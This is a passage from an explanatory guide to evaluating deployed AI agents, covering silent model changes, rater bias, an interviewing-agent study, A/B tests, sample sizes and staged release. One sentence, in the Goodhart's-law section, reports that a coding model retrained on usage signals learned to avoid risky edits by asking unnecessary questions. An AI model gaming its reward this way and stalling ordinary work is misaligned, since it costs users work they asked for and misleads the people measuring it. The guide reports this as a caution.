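Suppose the shop's agent handles 90% of simple refunds correctly and 50% of disputed ones. If disputed refunds grow from 20% of requests to 40%, the overall success rate falls from 82% to 74%, even though the agent performs as well as before on each kind. The shop can correct for this by calculating a success rate for each kind of request and weighting the rates in fixed proportions, such as last year's. This works only for differences the shop records. If this year's disputes are also more complicated, the success rate on disputes will fall, and the shop won't be able to tell from its logs whether the agent or the disputes changed.

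Many agents use a supplier's model over the internet, and the supplier can change the model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 of these services, from ten providers, every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. The study reported a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above the service's recent average, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. Its error rate is unknown because the researchers had no full record of when the models had changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make such checks cheap enough to repeat routinely, using only what an ordinary customer can see.

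These tests show that a model has changed, but not what the change did to the agent. For that, a team can save a set of requests, run the agent on them before and after the change, and calculate the drift statistic in *RADE* (2026):

drift = share of requests on which the two versions choose different outcomes

The outcomes are broad types, such as answering, refusing or escalating. If 40 of 500 saved requests end differently under the new version, the drift is 8%. Some of that may be ordinary variation, because the same agent can handle a request differently each time. The team should also run the old version twice and count how many outcomes differ. Someone then has to read the 40 requests to find out whether the new outcomes are better. The statistic misses changes within an outcome type, such as a refund that rises from $30 to $50.

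### Separating the rater from the agent

When people score an agent's work, each score combines three things:

score = agent's state + rater's severity + noise

The state is how good the agent is at the time. Severity is how much higher a rater's scores tend to be than another rater's, so it is negative for a stricter rater. Noise covers chance and the difficulty of the particular case.

Suppose rater A scores all of the first month's cases. In the second month, rater B, who is 0.79 standard deviations stricter, scores half of the cases, and the agent improves by 0.40 standard deviations.

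| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's state | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Rater A's average | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Rater B's average | – | −0.39 |
| Average of all scores | 0.00 | 0.005 |

B scores more harshly, which lowers the overall average by half of 0.79 and cancels almost the entire improvement. To recover the improvement, the team compares A's and B's scores within the second month. Both rated the same version of the agent, so the gap of 0.79 must come from the raters. Adding 0.79 to B's scores brings the average back to 0.40.

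This adjustment requires the raters to overlap. If B had replaced A, the team couldn't have separated a stricter rater from a worse agent. It also requires the team to assign cases without regard to difficulty, or B may look strict only because B got the hard ones. The adjustment can't detect a change if both raters become stricter, though asking them to rescore some old recordings might reveal it. An LLM judge needs the same treatment, because a new version of the judge is in effect a new rater.

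### A study of a job-interviewing agent

The figure of 0.79 comes from *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, October 2026), a working paper on Zara, a voice-and-video agent that interviews job applicants for micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, using a checklist of nine categories such as latency, audio quality and conversation structure. One reviewer scored interviews in every batch. The stricter reviewer joined in May and scored roughly half of each batch after that.

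The raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjustment for reviewers, they rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. The first reviewer's scores also rose, which is a useful check because, taken alone, they need no adjustment.

One severity figure per reviewer would not have been enough, because the gap between the reviewers depended on what they were rating. The second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than the first on latency, only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and more lenient on critical failures. The overall gap also varied between batches, from 0.53 to 0.90, so treating it as constant is an approximation.

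The combined score also hid a rise in critical failures, mostly sound and picture falling out of sync. These went from 2.8% of interviews to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5%. A fault in the recording system may have caused some of them. For several weeks, the agent's checklist results improved while critical failures became more common. The reviewers' overall impression, on a scale from 1 to 10, showed no clear trend.

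Some of the improvement may have come from changes in the applicants. Between March and May, software jobs grew from 17% to 27% of interviews. Later, the share of referred applicants fell from 79% to 44%. The recordings included no information about the applicant or the job, so Zhang and Esposito could not adjust for either change.

They also estimated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. In a typical week, the agent's state moved by about 0.086 standard deviations for reasons that the firm's record of releases didn't explain. The variances of these weekly movements add up, so the variance over five weeks is 5 × 0.086², or 0.037. Adding about 0.003 for the uncertainty left after the last batch gives 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.20. That is as large as the improvement around the agent's biggest release, so after about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer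 tell whether a change of that size had happened.

The five-week estimate has a wide interval, from 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the unexplained movement came from a single jump in late May, long after the latest release. When Zhang and Esposito allowed for that jump, they found no measurable drift in the rest. The study is good evidence that an agent can change between releases, but it only weakly supports the idea that an evaluation loses its value at a steady rate.

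Support tickets gave a partly independent check. The number of tickets about interviews did not fall, but the firm was conducting many more interviews. Tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month, and interview tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. Applicants who want a job may be reluctant to complain, so tickets are better evidence of the direction of a change than of its size.

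None of this shows that evaluating the agent made it better. The firm evaluated the whole deployment, so it had no comparison group, and none of the code changes cited an evaluation finding. Changes were no more common in the week after reviewers signed off a batch than expected by chance, although the test could easily have missed a real link. To measure the effect, the firm would have had to record which finding led to each repair and deliberately evaluate more in some periods than in others.

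The authors also have ties to the firm. micro1's *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026) names Esposito as its chief economist. Ansari, micro1's chief executive, wrote *No Last Mile* (2026) with Esposito, Zhang and other colleagues. They argue that demand for human evaluation of AI will persist even as models improve. micro1 recruits people for such work and benefits from the conclusion that evaluations need repeating, so the result is worth testing on an agent in which the researchers have no stake.

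### How often to evaluate

Frequent evaluations cost money, while rare ones leave a team making decisions on old information. Zhang and Esposito derive the interval that balances the two. If a batch costs c and the team runs one every h weeks, evaluation costs c / h per week. Between batches, uncertainty grows by q each week, so on average it is qh / 2 higher than just after a batch. If each unit of uncertainty costs k per week in bad decisions, then

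cost per week = c / h + kqh / 2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

h = √(2c / (kq))

With c = $500, k = $1,000 and q = 0.04, the interval is √(1,000 / 40) = 5 weeks. Evaluation then costs $100 a week and uncertainty another $100. Evaluating either twice or half as often would raise the total from $200 to $250, so a team can estimate k roughly without losing much.

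The match with the interviewing study's five weeks is a coincidence. The agent in that study had an unexplained drift of 0.086² (about 0.0074) a week, which would give an interval of nearly 12 weeks at these costs. Zhang and Esposito did not calculate an optimal interval for it because they knew neither k nor the cost of a batch.

The formula assumes that each batch leaves little uncertainty and that the agent drifts gradually. Since agents also change in jumps, a team should run an extra evaluation after every release and whenever a check suggests that the model has changed. It should also consider how fast it can fix problems, because an evaluation that can't change any decision is not useful. In the interviewing study, findings arrived roughly every two weeks, but the firm released only three changes to the agent's behaviour in five months.

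### Comparing versions on live requests

An A/B test avoids most of these problems by running both versions at the same time on randomly assigned users. Harder requests or a changed mix of users affect both versions about equally. If reviewers score a shuffled set of cases from both versions without knowing which version handled each, a strict reviewer lowers both averages by a similar amount.

In a test at the company T-Tech, the support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* replaced a scripted bot for half of the participating customers for eight days. Each group had about 17,500 conversations.

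| | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Operators' time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Customer came back within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Customer came back within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Customer came back within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average customer rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |

T-Tech assigned each customer to one version. If it had assigned each conversation separately, a customer who got a wrong answer from one version might have returned to the other, and the first version's error could have affected the second's results. When employees work alongside the agent, it can be better to randomise the employees, as Jia did on Taobao, because their habits carry over from one customer to the next. However, the agent may change how many chats employees handle at once or which problems they receive, in which case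 the two groups' work would no longer be comparable.

The new agent's advantage in return rate was 5.2 percentage points after 48 hours but only 2.9 after five days, so part of the early gain seems to have come from returns that were delayed rather than prevented. A team should choose the waiting period before the test starts and count every customer assigned to either version, including those who gave up.

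T-Tech chose its agent in an earlier nine-day trial, where live results contradicted an offline test. One version imitated the style of human operators' replies more closely, and an LLM judge preferred it in 74% of offline comparisons, excluding ties. But that style didn't help real customers. The version closed 78.6% of live conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the other version, and experts found critical errors in 2.8% of its reviewed conversations, compared with 0.9%.

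### Outcomes beyond acceptance

Acceptance is a noisy measure of a suggestion's quality, even when experts decide what to accept. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov et al., 2026) examined 9,370 suggestions that T-Tech's support operators had rejected and found that 37% were rejected because of the operator's preference or because a step was optional. The researchers therefore ran A/B tests in which they measured the operators' working time and had other operators grade the results without knowing which system had produced them.

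The system cut working time per customer by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds, compared with operators working alone. An earlier stage of the system saved only 16% in a second test against an existing chatbot with scripted steps. Work quality did not differ significantly in either test. The two savings aren't directly comparable, but a team should expect a smaller gain when the alternative already automates part of the work. The control group should get whatever customers would get without the new version.

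For coding agents, an alternative to measuring acceptance is measuring how much of the code developers keep. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain report a test at Cursor, a coding tool company, in which half of the agents could search code by meaning as well as by exact text. Developers kept 0.3% more of the code from agents with the extra search, and 2.6% more in large projects. Dissatisfied follow-up requests were 2.2% more common without the extra search. The company gives no margins of error, so the smallest of these effects is hard to judge.

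Goodhart's law applies to these outcomes too. According to a summary of Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company retrained its model on signals from real use and released a new version every five hours. The model's edits lasted longer, but it also learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions.

An agent that interviews job applicants can be judged on much later outcomes, such as whether the people hired stay in the job. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. People made the hiring decisions in every group. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) summarises the results: applicants assigned to the AI received more job offers, started more jobs and were more likely to stay for the short period measured. The same outcomes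 could be used to compare two versions of an agent. *Better Together* (2025) reports an earlier randomised test of micro1's own interviewing agent with about 37,000 applicants. The final human interviewers didn't know which applicants the agent had screened, so their opinion of AI couldn't affect the result.

### How many requests a test needs

The rarer a failure, the more requests a test needs to detect a change in it. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

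requests per version = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them.

| Change to detect | Requests per version |
|---|---|
| Success rate rises from 80% to 85% | about 920 |
| Critical failures fall from 1% to 0.5% | about 4,800 |
| Critical failures fall from 0.1% to 0.05% | about 48,000 |

The formula treats requests as independent, so a test in which the same customers return many times needs more requests. Reviewing is often the bigger obstacle. If only an expert can recognise a critical failure and each case takes ten minutes, the cases in the middle row would take about 1,600 hours to review for the two versions combined.

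A team can reduce the amount of reviewing needed by setting a maximum failure rate and testing whether the new version stays below it. T-Tech's limit for critical errors was 5%. Reviewers checked 722 parts of the new agent's conversations and found a rate of 0.7%, with an interval from 0.3% to 1.6%. Those 722 parts were easily enough to show that the agent met the limit, but far too few to detect a slight improvement in the next version. For the rarest failures, a team may have to rely on planted errors and automatic counts of warning signs.

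### Limiting harm during a test

A team can first run the new version in shadow mode, alongside the old one but unseen by customers. The new version receives a copy of each live request and decides what to do, but the harness intercepts any action that would change something, such as a payment. The team then compares the two versions' decisions. This puts no customer at risk, but the comparison becomes less useful after the first reply, because the customer is responding to the old version. If the new version would have asked a different question, the team can't know how the customer would have answered it.

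The next step is a staged release, in which the new version handles a small share of requests and gets more if nothing goes wrong. According to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Nubank starts new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic and watches self-service, satisfaction, escalations and errors. If an agent handles 10,000 requests a week and a new version fails critically on 2% of them, a full release would cause about 200 critical failures a week, while a release to 1% of traffic would cause about two.

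Sending only a small share of requests to the new version limits harm, but it also limits what the team can learn. In the first 100 requests, a failure that affects 1% of requests has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and one that affects 0.1% has only a 10% chance. A first week without failures therefore rules out mainly common faults. The team should also decide in advance what would stop the release and when it will choose between the versions. If it checks the results every day and stops at the first significant difference, it will often pick a winner by chance.

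A team can stop an agent from acting alone on one kind of request without withdrawing the whole agent. The system that Borovkov and colleagues describe monitors each kind of request separately. When one kind crosses a safety limit, the system stops acting alone on those requests and returns to making suggestions for an operator to approve.

Monitoring has to continue after release, when there is no longer a control group. T-Tech's agent made errors in 9.3% of reviewed interactions in the A/B test and in 12.1% of 13,615 reviewed consultations in the first weeks after launch. The agent may have got worse, but the requests and the review samples may also have differed. The difference could also be chance, because the 9.3% came from a few hundred interactions at most. Keeping a small random group of customers on the old version would have given T-Tech a current error rate for comparison.
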